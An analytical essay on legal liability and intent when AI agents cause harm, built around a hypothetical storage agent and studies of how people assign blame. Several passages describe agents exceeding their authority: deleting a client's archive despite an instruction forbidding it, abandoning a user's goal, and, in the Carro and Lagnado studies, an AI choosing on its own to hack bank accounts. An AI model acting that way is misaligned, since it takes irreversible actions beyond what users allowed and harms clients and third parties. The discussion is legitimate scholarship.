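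The contractor rule distinguishes employers from customers by how much they control the way the work is done. Applied literally, it could perversely make a user who writes detailed limits more liable than one who writes none, because the first would look more like an employer. To avoid this, courts would need to treat an instruction such as "delete nothing without asking" as forbidding one method rather than as controlling the others.

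Drift may also be rare. In Gervais and Nay's fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. If that is typical, most divergences will be cases of collaborative planning, and the outcome will depend on what the user approved and whether the product should have prompted the user first.

### Dividing the storage case

Suppose the storage firm's product lets the agent delete files without approval unless the customer changes a setting, and the developer's tests showed that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong ones. The two methods would probably divide responsibility for the lost archive as follows.

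| Storage user | Mukherjee and Chang | Yao |
|---|---|---|
| Set no limits | Light for the user, heavy for the developer and deployer | Mainly the developer or deployer, because the user chose only the goal |
| Wrote "delete nothing without asking" | Very light for the user, heavy for the developer if it knew that its agent loses limits | The developer or deployer, because the user had refused this method |
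| Had watched two deletions | Moderate or heavy for the user, still heavy for the others | Shared, because the user ignored warning signs |

The methods differ more when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault, so the client would get nothing. Yao would still make the developer pay if the agent had abandoned the user's goal.

Yao's method also depends heavily on the log, which is often controlled by a company that may be liable. Yao proposes that courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them. If the storage firm ran the agent on its own machines and kept no log, courts would hold the missing log against the firm.

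A party with a small share of responsibility can still owe a large sum. Suppose the client loses $50,000 and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the user's firm. If each pays only its own share, the firm owes $10,000. If all three are jointly liable, the client can collect the full $50,000 from the firm, which must then try to recover $40,000 from the other two.

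A jury may also want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), three mock jurors assigned 15% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the system, and that share then had to go to the deployer, the user or the victim.

### Is shared intent just carelessness?

The main objection to Hilbert's account is that choosing a system that will sometimes do harm is different from intending the harm. A car manufacturer knows that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes, but it does not intend the deaths. A developer may intend to release an agent that has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong archive without intending any archive to be lost. This distinction is clearest for a single run, though the chance of at least one loss rises with the number of runs.

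Hilbert grades intent with the Model Penal Code's four mental states, from purpose down to negligence. But under the Code, only purpose counts as intent, and a negligent person may never have thought of the harm. So what Hilbert calls less specific intent is often recklessness or negligence. Hilbert's comparison with parents has the same problem. Parents who let an unprepared teenager drive may be liable for poor supervision, but nobody would say they intended the crash. The label matters because a deployer's insurer might refuse to pay for harm that a court called intentional.

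Company law offers a better argument for combining several people's states of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which Mukherjee and Chang cite, an appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's knowledge. Suppose the developer knows that its model loses limits during long jobs, the deployer knows that approval is off by default, and the user knows that many old archives belong to clients. Anyone who knew all three facts would see that a client's archive was at risk.

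But a bank can require its employees to share information, while the developer, deployer and user are separate parties who may never speak to one another. Adding up what they know would produce a state of mind that none of them had. Even together, they would know only that there was a risk of loss, not that a loss was practically certain. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer should have warned the deployer, and whether the deployer should have warned the user.

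### Means that the agent chose

Hilbert also relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it was nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". Someone who burns down a building for the insurance money cannot claim to have intended only the payment. In the storage case, deleting the archive was a means to a lower bill, so the user may seem to have intended the deletion too.

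However, Anscombe was writing about means that a person takes. The user's means was to run an agent, and the agent then chose deletion from several ways of saving money. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act can be intentional under one description but not another, which is a reason to distinguish the user's choice from the agent's. A man who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that it belongs to someone else, does not intentionally saw someone else's plank. Similarly, the user who set no limits intentionally had the bill cut, but did not intentionally have a client's archive destroyed. Hilbert's test also depends on the description under which a party's conduct was intentional, so it should lead to the same conclusion.

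A means chosen by an agent can become the user's if the user understands and accepts it. The researcher in *Agents of Chaos* did this when she twice approved the "nuclear" reset of the mail account. So does a user who knows that deleting a client's archive is the only way to reach the target and orders the agent to reach it anyway. But approval is not always enough. Yao notes that people may get used to confirmation requests, and a user who approves a deletion out of habit, without reading the command, has authorised it without knowing what it will destroy.

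Anscombe's principle also doesn't cover side effects. If the agent moves the archive to a cheaper tier and an automatic rule later erases it, only the move is the means of saving money. Even if the user had approved the move, the principle would give no reason to say they intended the loss.

### Liability for a category of harm

Hilbert replies that liability does not require anyone to have intended the specific output, only that people's intentional decisions made that *category* of output a foreseeable risk of the system they chose to operate. On this account, the storage firm could be liable because wrongful deletion was foreseeable, even though nobody foresaw the loss of this archive.

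This is a good reason to hold people liable, but giving it concedes that they need not have intended the harm. The defendants in the cases Hilbert cites for it didn't have to intend harm either. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the court upheld a finding of negligence. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was a claim of negligent design over a feature that displayed a driver's speed. In *Bushey*, the government had to pay for the drunken sailor's damage to the dry dock even though it was not at fault. The reply therefore brings the fourth view close to the foreseeability view, but with more parties held liable.

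It also does not settle how to divide the fault. Yao points out that showing a general kind of failure was foreseeable may establish that someone had a duty of care, but it does not determine each party's share when several could foresee the failure. Hilbert acknowledges this gap and suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for the whole unless it proves that its share is smaller.

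A court could also look at what each party was able to prevent. The developer could train the model to stay within its limits, and the deployer could require approval by default. The user's firm had fewer ways to change the agent, but only the firm could have found out whose archive it was and made a copy.

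## When a known probability amounts to intent

Suppose the storage firm starts running its agent for other companies too, 10,000 times a year. Its logs show that about one run in a thousand deletes files belonging to someone who never agreed to the deletion. The firm doesn't want this, and it almost certainly won't happen on any single run, but the firm can expect about ten of these deletions a year.

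On the foreseeability view, the firm can be responsible for these deletions without having intended any. If the agent's acts are the firm's own, the odds of a deletion hardly matter. People who think intent is shared would add that the firm accepted those odds. This case is hardest for the narrow view, because probability is relevant to what users know but not to what they want.

### Trying until it happens

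People can intend results that probably won't happen. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is very unlikely. The assassin intends the death whether or not the shot hits. If a kill didn't count as intended because it was unlikely, anyone could attempt long shots with impunity.

Suppose an image generator blocks sexual pictures of real people, but its filter fails once in 500 attempts. A user who wants such a picture enters the same prompt repeatedly, discards the harmless results and stops when the forbidden one appears. The chance of success is 0.2% on each attempt and about 86% over 1,000 attempts, but the user's purpose is the same from the first attempt to the last. The user would have intended to get the picture even if they had given up after ten attempts.

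An illustrator might also run a prompt 1,000 times, because the lettering on a concert poster keeps coming out wrong. If the filter fails once and the illustrator deletes the result, the illustrator did not intend that result, even if the odds were the same for both users, because the two were trying to get different things.

It also makes no difference if the forbidden picture was impossible, provided the user thought it was possible. Ashton gives the example of a bomber who unknowingly buys a fake bomb from the police. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, people in England can be guilty of attempting a crime they could not have completed.

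Mukherjee and Chang think users of image generators keep almost complete control, because they can try different prompts and select the pictures they like. Users of agents usually can't select results, because an agent that deletes an archive, for example, has done the damage before its user sees anything. But a spiteful user who knows that an agent occasionally deletes archives could have it tidy a client's folder every night until the archive disappears. That user intended the deletion, even if it was unlikely on any particular night.

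### Ten thousand runs

Knowledge requires practical certainty, so the odds do matter here. The formula for stray deletions over many steps, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, also applies to whole runs if they are independent. The figures below assume a 0.1% chance of deleting someone else's files on each run.

| Runs | Chance of at least one deletion | Expected number of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
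| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A firm that plans 10,000 runs can therefore be practically certain that somebody will lose files, but only if it knows the rate for its own work. Suppose 0.1% is a published average, and that one firm in a hundred has folders so badly organised that the agent makes this mistake on 10% of runs, while in the other firms it never does. A firm that knows only the average then has about a 1% chance of any deletion, even over 10,000 runs. It could soon tell from its own logs which kind of firm it is, because a badly organised firm would almost never get through 100 runs without a mistake.

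Even a firm with good logs may not "know" in the legal sense. The Model Penal Code requires practical certainty that the firm's conduct will cause the result. The firm is far from certain that any one run will cause a deletion, but it is practically certain that a whole year's work will cause one somewhere. The Code's wording allows either the single run or the year's work to count as the conduct.

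### Why a builder is not a knowing killer

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes *statistical knowledge* from *individualised knowledge*. A company that puts up enough tall buildings can be almost certain that some workers will die, however careful it is, but the law does not treat it as having killed them knowingly. The company has statistical knowledge, while someone who demolishes a house knowing that a particular person is inside has individualised knowledge.

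Simons largely defends the distinction. Exposing one person to near-certain death is much harder to justify than spreading small risks over many people, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. If each part of an activity is justified, doing more of it does not by itself make the activity a knowing wrong.

American tort law has a similar limit. Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people intend a result if they act with the purpose of producing it or know that it is "substantially certain" to follow. But the commentary would restrict the knowledge test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area". So a railway that can be sure its trains will injure some people over the years does not intend those injuries. This part of the Restatement covers physical and emotional harm, so a court could apply it to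 lost files only by analogy.

The limit makes sense for agents. Suppose 200 small firms each run the same agent 50 times. Across all 10,000 runs they can expect ten deletions, but each firm has only about a 5% chance of causing one. If one large firm makes all 10,000 runs with the same care, the expected harm is the same. It would be odd to call the large firm an intentional wrongdoer and the small firms merely unlucky. The large firm could also avoid the label by splitting itself into 200 subsidiaries.

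On the other side, victims lose just as much when nobody knew beforehand who they would be. Someone who hides one poisoned bottle among a thousand on a supermarket shelf knows that a customer will be poisoned. The fact that each bottle had only a 0.1% chance of being the poisoned one would be no defence. A firm that expects ten deletions and runs the agent anyway has likewise accepted that about ten people will lose files. It may also have less excuse than the builder, because it can often prevent the harm by changing a setting.

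A firm that takes reasonable care is not much like the poisoner, because nothing justifies putting the bottle on the shelf, while each run of the agent does useful work and is very unlikely to hurt anyone. A firm that refuses a cheap fix is more like the poisoner, but recklessness already covers its conduct, because it knows about the risk and has no good reason to take it.

Scale does affect which precautions are reasonable. Suppose each deletion costs its victim $50,000 and a $20,000 ownership check would prevent nearly all of them. Over 50 runs, the expected loss is $2,500, so the check isn't worth its cost. Over 10,000 runs, the expected loss is $500,000, and a firm that knows this and still refuses to pay for the check looks reckless.

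The Restatement's limit would not protect every large user either. Suppose a firm holds files for only three clients and uses one command to launch 10,000 runs on their folders tonight. The firm makes a single decision, knowing that at least one of the three is practically certain to lose files by morning. This is much closer to individualised knowledge. If the firm instead ran the agent once a night, 10,000 runs would take 27 years, and the firm could reconsider every evening.

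The limit could also let a company with a million customers escape a finding of intent because its potential victims are not a small class, while a firm with three clients could not, even though the larger company may do more damage. "Localized area" is also hard to apply to data, since one client's files may be stored on servers in several countries.

### Would the user have acted anyway?

English judges usually leave the meaning of intent to the jury's good sense, but that is little help to someone who wants a program to check for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a mathematical definition. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act not affected that outcome.

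The definition requires the probabilities a person assigned to different results and a *utility*, a number for how much they valued each possible state of the world. It assumes that people choose the action with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the average utility weighted by probability. The test then has three steps:

1. Compare the chosen action *a* with a reference action *a*′, such as doing nothing.
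2. Find the smallest set of results *O* for which EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it). These are the results the person acted in order to affect.
3. Among the values those results could take, the person intends the one with the highest expected utility.

The storage user had watched two deletions in ten runs, and so expects a 20% chance of another. Suppose this user values a lower bill at 100, the loss of the client's archive at −50, and the trouble of running the agent at −1. The expected utility of running it is 100 − 1 − (0.2 × 50) = 89. If the bill were going to fall anyway, not running the agent would be worth 100, so the user would not run it. If instead the archive faced the same 20% risk either way, not running the agent would be worth −10, and the user would still run it. The user therefore intended the lower bill but not the deletion.

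The other two storage users get the same verdict, because none of the three gained anything from the loss itself. The verdict would be the same even if deletion were certain, as long as the saving didn't depend on it. Running the agent would then be worth 49, and the user would still have no reason to run it if the bill were going to fall anyway. The definition captures purpose but not knowledge. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) shows that the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance does not intend the passengers' deaths under this definition, for the same reason.

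The answer changes if deleting the archive is the only way to cut the bill. If the archive were going to disappear anyway, the bill would fall without the agent, and not running it would be worth 50 rather than 49. The user therefore intended the deletion.

But this depends on how we describe the events. Suppose we separate "the agent removes the files" from "the client loses its only copy". Fixing only the client's loss would not lower the bill, so the user intended to remove the files but not to deprive the client of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a version of the trolley problem where someone diverts a runaway trolley into one man to stop it before it kills five. If we model the collision and the death as separate events, the person intends only the collision. If we model them as one event, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that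 intention is "very much model dependent". In court, a defendant would always have a reason to separate the events.

The choice of reference action also matters. Suppose a user who dislikes the client would value the archive's loss at 50 and leaves the instruction vague, which creates a 0.1% chance of deletion. Compared with not running the agent, the user acted only for the lower bill, since the expected pleasure of the client's loss is 0.05, less than the trouble of running the agent. But compared with a clear instruction that would cut the bill just as well and never touch the archive, being vague gains the user only the chance of hurting the client, so the user intended the deletion. The clear instruction is the better comparison if the question is why the user left out the limit.

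Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that people often say "hope" instead of "intend" when a result is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. But this usage should not excuse the distant assassin or the user who keeps trying to get a forbidden picture.

They measure blameworthiness separately, and that measure does depend on probability. It is how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was burdensome. The user who had watched two deletions could have chosen not to run the agent, so the score is 0.2. For the firm planning 10,000 runs, the score for at least one deletion is 0.99995. A court could also use the probability that the user *should* have assigned, so the user who set no limits would not score zero just because they never thought about the danger.

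A high score does not prove wrongdoing. On this measure, someone who diverts a trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think the choice is reasonable. For much the same reason, the builder would score almost 1 for at least one death.

### Ashton's broader definitions

Ashton starts from criminal law and wants the definitions of intent to cover side effects. The definitions are meant for algorithms, but their requirements could apply to any decision-maker, including users. A person *directly* intends a result if they had a choice of actions, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that their action could cause it. They must also have aimed at the result, explicitly or implicitly. They implicitly aimed at it if they thought another available action was less likely to cause it.

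The implicit version is far too broad. It implies that the storage user who had watched two deletions directly intended the next one, because this user knew that another was possible and that not running the agent would be safer. The same is true of the user who wrote "delete nothing without asking", if they thought there was even a small chance that the agent would ignore the instruction. Only a user who never thought about deletion would not count as intending it. By the same reasoning, anyone who drives to work knowing that walking is less likely to kill a pedestrian intends to kill one.

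Ashton defends the clause with the example of someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. A court would infer an aim from that choice, but mainly because firing made serious harm so likely and there was no innocent reason to do it. Ashton also concedes that a self-driving car that always chose the action least likely to cause harm might never leave the garage. Without the implicit clause, none of the three storage users directly intended the loss. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 paper, avoids the problem by counting a result as directly intended only if the person desired it.

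Ashton's definition of *oblique* intent is more useful. A person obliquely intends a side effect if they think it is almost certain to follow from either the action or the action's success. In Ashton's example, the aircraft bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, but the passengers will almost certainly die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Similarly, suppose an agent has a 5% chance of cutting the storage bill by 80%, and can do so only by deleting the archive. If the user knows this, they obliquely intend the client's loss, even though it is unlikely.

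Ashton makes "almost certain" precise with a threshold *C* between 0 and 1. A person obliquely intends a side effect if its probability, either overall or given success, is above *C*. If *C* is 99%, the probability is far below the threshold for the user who had watched two deletions. For the firm running its agent at scale, it is below the threshold for each run but above it if the firm plans 4,603 runs as a single action. The firm's attitude is the same whether it plans 4,602 runs or 4,603, so a court using this test would still need something like Simons's distinction to decide whether to treat the runs as a single action.

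The table shows whether each user intended the client's loss under these definitions.

| User | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ashton, direct intent | Ashton, oblique intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set no limits and never thought of deletion | No | No | No |
| Wrote "delete nothing without asking" | No | Yes, if they foresaw any remaining chance | No |
| Had watched two deletions | No | Yes | No |
| Knew that the target required deletion | Yes, if deletion and loss are one event | Yes | Yes |
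| Planned 10,000 runs with a known 0.1% risk | No | Yes | Yes, if the runs are one action |

The instruction "delete nothing without asking" could matter even at 10,000 runs. In Ashton's version, people cannot obliquely intend the opposite of what they directly intend. A firm that sincerely tries to prevent unapproved deletions therefore does not intend them, however often it runs the agent. But if the firm knows that its agent regularly loses the instruction, and keeps adding it only to have something to show a court, it is not sincerely trying to prevent those deletions.

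## How people judge the user when a machine departs from its orders

Jurors hear what happened and decide who is to blame, without assigning utilities to outcomes or checking whether a probability is above 99%. They may see the user differently if the agent chose its own methods. The storage user, for example, asked only for a smaller bill. If people think the agent's decision to delete the archive came between that request and the loss, they may hold the user less responsible than someone who had deleted it personally.

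### Why ordinary judgment matters

Both American negligence law and the English law of intent leave a great deal to jurors. Judges also rely on common sense about causes, as H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law*. They found that both ordinary speakers and courts usually treat a person's free and deliberate act as the cause of the harm that follows, even if someone else's earlier act made it possible. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, most people would say the burglar caused the theft. People have had much less practice deciding whether an AI agent's choice counts as the cause in the same way.

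However, common opinion does not settle what the law should do. Courts exclude some evidence because jurors would give it too much weight. And if people blame a user less merely because someone describes the software in more detail, at least one of their two judgments is probably wrong.

### A request to "generate money quickly"

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of a case much like the storage case. People recruited online in Britain and the United States read about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI system. In the basic story, he asks it to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

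Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, how far each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

In the first study, 50 people rated Henry 45 and the AI 78 for blame, 42 and 80 for causing the losses, and 38 and 68 for foreseeability. Participants mentioned intent or foreseeability in 26% of the explanations of their ratings, autonomy in 20% and a broken norm in 18%.

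Participants gave Henry a low score for cause, even though they put the likelihood of the losses without him at only 38. They seem to have been judging something closer to proximate cause than whether his request made a difference.

In the second study, Carro and Lagnado divided about 160 people among three versions of the story. When Henry explicitly ordered the AI to break into the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When he asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated his blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. In the third version, Henry gave no order. He told the AI that he wanted money for a political campaign, and it decided that wealth would increase its own influence. Participants rated his blame at 49 and the AI's at 73.

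The fall from 87 to 50 is not clear evidence that the AI's choice of means weakens the link to the user, because the first two versions also differ in what Henry wanted. In the first, he wanted a crime and the story calls him "malicious", while in the second he asked for something harmless. Comparing the second and third versions is a better test of the effect of the AI's independence, because Henry is innocent in both. The AI is far more independent in the third, where it chooses the goal as well as the method, yet Henry's blame hardly changed.

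Carro and Lagnado favour autonomy as the explanation for their overall results, though they acknowledge that the last step made no significant difference. A simpler explanation is that people mainly responded to what Henry had asked for. An experiment to separate the two would have to keep his aim criminal and vary only who picks the method, for instance by having him order the AI to rob the bank by any method it chooses.

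An average blame rating of 49 is also odd for a man who asked for nothing. The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 points, so many people must have put him far above or below the middle. Twelve jurors drawn from this group could easily start out divided.

None of the five studies asked whether Henry intended the hacking. A participant can rate his blame at 50 because they think he was careless to give a powerful system such a vague request, while believing that he never meant to rob anyone. The ratings are therefore more relevant to negligence than to an offence that requires intent.

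### Swapping the human and the AI

Carro and Lagnado then had another 160 people read stories in which the AI gives the instruction and Henry carries it out. When the AI told him to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. When the AI explicitly told him to hack the bank and he obeyed, they rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57.

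Comparing these figures with the second study shows that blame depends heavily on who is human. For the same vague instruction, participants gave a human a blame rating of about 50 and an AI 26. For the same decision to hack, they gave a human 94 and an AI 74. For obeying an explicit order, they gave a human 87 and an AI 47, presumably because people think a person can refuse. However, some participants may not have taken the AI that gives orders seriously, since in these stories it wants money to launch its own political campaign.

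Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier experiment with two humans (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024), in which people generally thought the person who carried out a harmful act had caused it more than the person who ordered it. When an AI carried out the order, people thought the person who gave it had caused the harm more than the AI had. So a user who orders a crime can expect to be held more responsible if an AI carries it out than if a human does. People still treat an AI's choice as a choice, but they give it less weight than a human's.

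### Adding a developer, or another component

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Henry ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system despite knowing from tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, Henry asked only for money, and the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The table gives the average blame ratings from the second, fourth and fifth studies.

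| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks only for money | 50 | 74 | – |
| User asks for nothing | 49 | 73 | – |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks only for money, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hacking, AI has two components | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | – |
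| User asks only for money, AI has two components | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | – |

A user who wanted the crime received a blame rating of around 90 whether or not the story included a reckless developer or a second component. The innocent user benefited from both additions. When the developer was included, his blame fell from 50 to 36, his causal rating from 51 to 38 and his foreseeability rating from 42 to 25, while the AI's ratings did not change significantly. His ratings fell even though, in this version, he was at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

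With two components, Henry's causal rating fell from 51 to 25. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could have given responsibility to the extra component without taking any from him.

Both falls are probably somewhat smaller than they look. They come from comparing separate groups of people, and the second study's story included a passage about Henry's political campaign that the later stories left out. The first study is a better baseline because it used the basic story without the campaign, although only 50 people took part. Henry's ratings there were 42 for cause and 45 for blame. Against that baseline, the developer's presence lowered his blame rating by about 9 points and his causal rating by only 4, while describing two components lowered both by about 17.

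A drop of 17 points is still large for a change that has nothing to do with what Henry did or knew. Most agents are built this way, whether or not anyone mentions it. In court, a user's lawyer would have a reason to explain this architecture at length, while a lawyer for the injured client would do better to simply say "the AI".

When Henry ordered the hacking, participants rated the outcome as more foreseeable to the developer (81) than to him (71). Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants were thinking of harm in general, since the developer knew that the system could attack banks but not that Henry would use it to attack this one. If so, the ratings depend on how broadly each participant defined the harm, just as court decisions about foreseeability do.

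Carro and Lagnado found that people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts on its own, and they argue that this counts against the responsibility gap. But Matthias argued that holding humans responsible would be unfair if they could not predict or control the machine, and people's willingness to do it does not show that it is fair.

### Robots that act alone and drivers who should have been watching

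Researchers found that a machine's autonomy affects blame well before people could delegate tasks to language models. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) observed a delivery robot in a hospital, then ran an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. People might similarly blame a user less when an AI agent shows its reasoning.

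Furlough, Stokes and Gillan asked 164 people to divide the blame for workplace failures among a human, a robot and the surroundings. Participants blamed a non-autonomous robot only slightly more than the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, says that people usually blamed the autonomous robot, but the abstract printed below it reports that they blamed the human slightly more.

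*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) found that people blame the user of a self-driving vehicle less than a driver who causes the same harm. It also found that people blame soldiers less when they hand their duties to autonomous robots.

Awad and Levine (2020) found that when a human and a machine share control of a car and both fail, people blame the human more. Their stories described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In the stories where both failed, the main driver headed straight for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing. In others, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup took over and swerved into a pedestrian. Participants then rated the driver that made the mistake about 64 points higher than the other driver for blame and responsibility,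 on a 100-point scale, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with car manufacturers, and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. The size of the effect gives this worry only limited support. In the first two studies, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's. In the last study, a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic news articles about such a crash, and the difference was less than 3 points, which was statistically reliable but would rarely decide a case.

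### What people think the machine knew

Awad and Levine leave open what kind of mind, if any, people see in a self-driving car. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) put the question directly to 513 people in the United States. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions, a dry season follows and many local people become ill. In others, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

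Participants attributed about as much knowledge and desire to pollute to the robot as to the human and the company. Stuart and Kneer also let them choose more cautious wording, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, or that it "knew" in quotation marks, but they were no more inclined to use these phrases for the robot than for the human. Minjoo Joo found that people blamed AI systems more for real moral wrongs when they thought the systems had more humanlike minds, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024).

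A juror who believes that the storage agent knew what it was doing might treat it as an independent wrongdoer, like the burglar on the ladder, and excuse the user. Or the juror might count the agent's knowledge as the firm's, as agency law does with a human employee's, and blame the user for something nobody at the firm knew.

When people fell ill, participants in Stuart and Kneer's study blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed it less than when the rain had prevented any harm, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after harm occurs, people want a human to answer for it. That could mean more blame for users, but Stuart and Kneer did not test the suggestion, because they never asked participants how much blame the people behind the robot deserved.

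The study did find that participants put more blame on an employee or company unaware of the danger when, by bad luck, the dry season made people ill. Among equally careless storage users, the one whose agent happens to delete a client's archive will probably seem the most blameworthy.

### The nearest human

Outside the laboratory, people often first hear about an accident from the company involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines public accounts of several accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

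One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and misleading readings convinced the operators that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. For weeks, managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. News coverage still focused on human error, and was based largely on statements from officials and the plant's management. A presidential commission described deeper problems with the system, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

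Users of AI agents can end up in a similar position. Summer Yue accepted some of the blame for her lost emails, although her testing could not have exposed the fault. The risk is greater for a user who is recorded as approving the action. Suppose the storage agent lists 300 folders under unhelpful names, the product gives the user a minute to confirm, and the user clicks "yes". The log will contain the user's decision immediately before the loss, and much less about the company that designed the screen.

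Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that this can happen but not how often. In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, blame instead shifted away from the user and towards the developer, possibly because participants were told exactly what the developer had done wrong. At Three Mile Island, the public learned about the operators' errors before it learned about the managers' errors. If so, how people judge a user may depend on how much they find out about the others involved.

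### Why the studies disagree

In some of these experiments participants mostly blamed the machine, and in others they mostly blamed the human. Studies from 2025 are no more consistent. Carro and Lagnado report that Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso found that people assigned more responsibility to the AI in everyday collaboration, while Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado found similar ratings for humans and AI systems in healthcare.

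Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in who did something wrong. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it hardly mattered whether that was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This fits most of the other results. The Henry who asked for money had broken no rule and the AI had robbed a bank, so the AI got most of the blame. When only one of Awad and Levine's drivers made a mistake, people blamed that driver.

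Cases in which both the human and the machine have done wrong are harder, and the human's role seems to matter in them. A backup driver's job is to watch the machine, while people usually hand a task to an assistant so that they don't have to watch it. The studies also differ in method. Furlough and colleagues made participants divide the blame, whereas Carro and Lagnado let them give everyone a high score. Kim and Hinds asked people about failures they had been involved in, which gave them a reason to blame the robot. Wording could also matter. In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, the AI "took the initiative", which may encourage people to treat it as an independent actor.

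None of these experiments included a user who had forbidden the harmful act or had seen the machine do it before. If people blame whoever breaks a norm, they should be lenient with the storage user who wrote "delete nothing without asking", because the agent broke the only rule in the story. They should be harsher with the user who had watched two deletions, who is more like the driver who does nothing as the car heads for a pedestrian. The user who set no limits most resembles Henry. Some jurors may also suspect this user of being vague on purpose, and experiments on delegation show that this suspicion is sometimes justified.

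### Harmful side effects look intentional

Whether people think a side effect was intentional depends partly on whether it was bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in 2003 with a story about the chairman of a company, which he gave to 78 people in a Manhattan park. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he cares only about the profit, not the environment, and the programme goes ahead. Of those who read this story, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read a version in which the programme would *help* the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent. Only 23% of them said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, about an army lieutenant and his men, the corresponding figures were 77% and 30%.

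The chairman has the same attitude in both stories. Under the Model Penal Code, he affected the environment knowingly but not purposely in each. So if an offence requires purpose, jurors who follow their ordinary sense of "intentional" may convict someone who acted only knowingly. This risk is greatest for the user who knew that the savings target required deleting the client's archive. That user acted knowingly, but jurors might well say that the user deleted it on purpose, especially if an email showed that the user didn't care about the client.

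The effect might also hurt the user who had watched two deletions, although Knobe's experiments did not test a case like that. The vice-president tells the chairman that the harm *will* happen, while this user faced a risk of perhaps 20%. If jurors react in the same way to a risk, they will call legally reckless conduct intentional. A judge could ask them to suppose that the agent had deleted, without being asked, a file that was exposing the client to fraud, and that the user had known there was a 20% chance of this and hadn't cared. Few people would say that the user had intentionally protected the client. Jurors who agree should ask themselves why they want to call the harmful result intentional.

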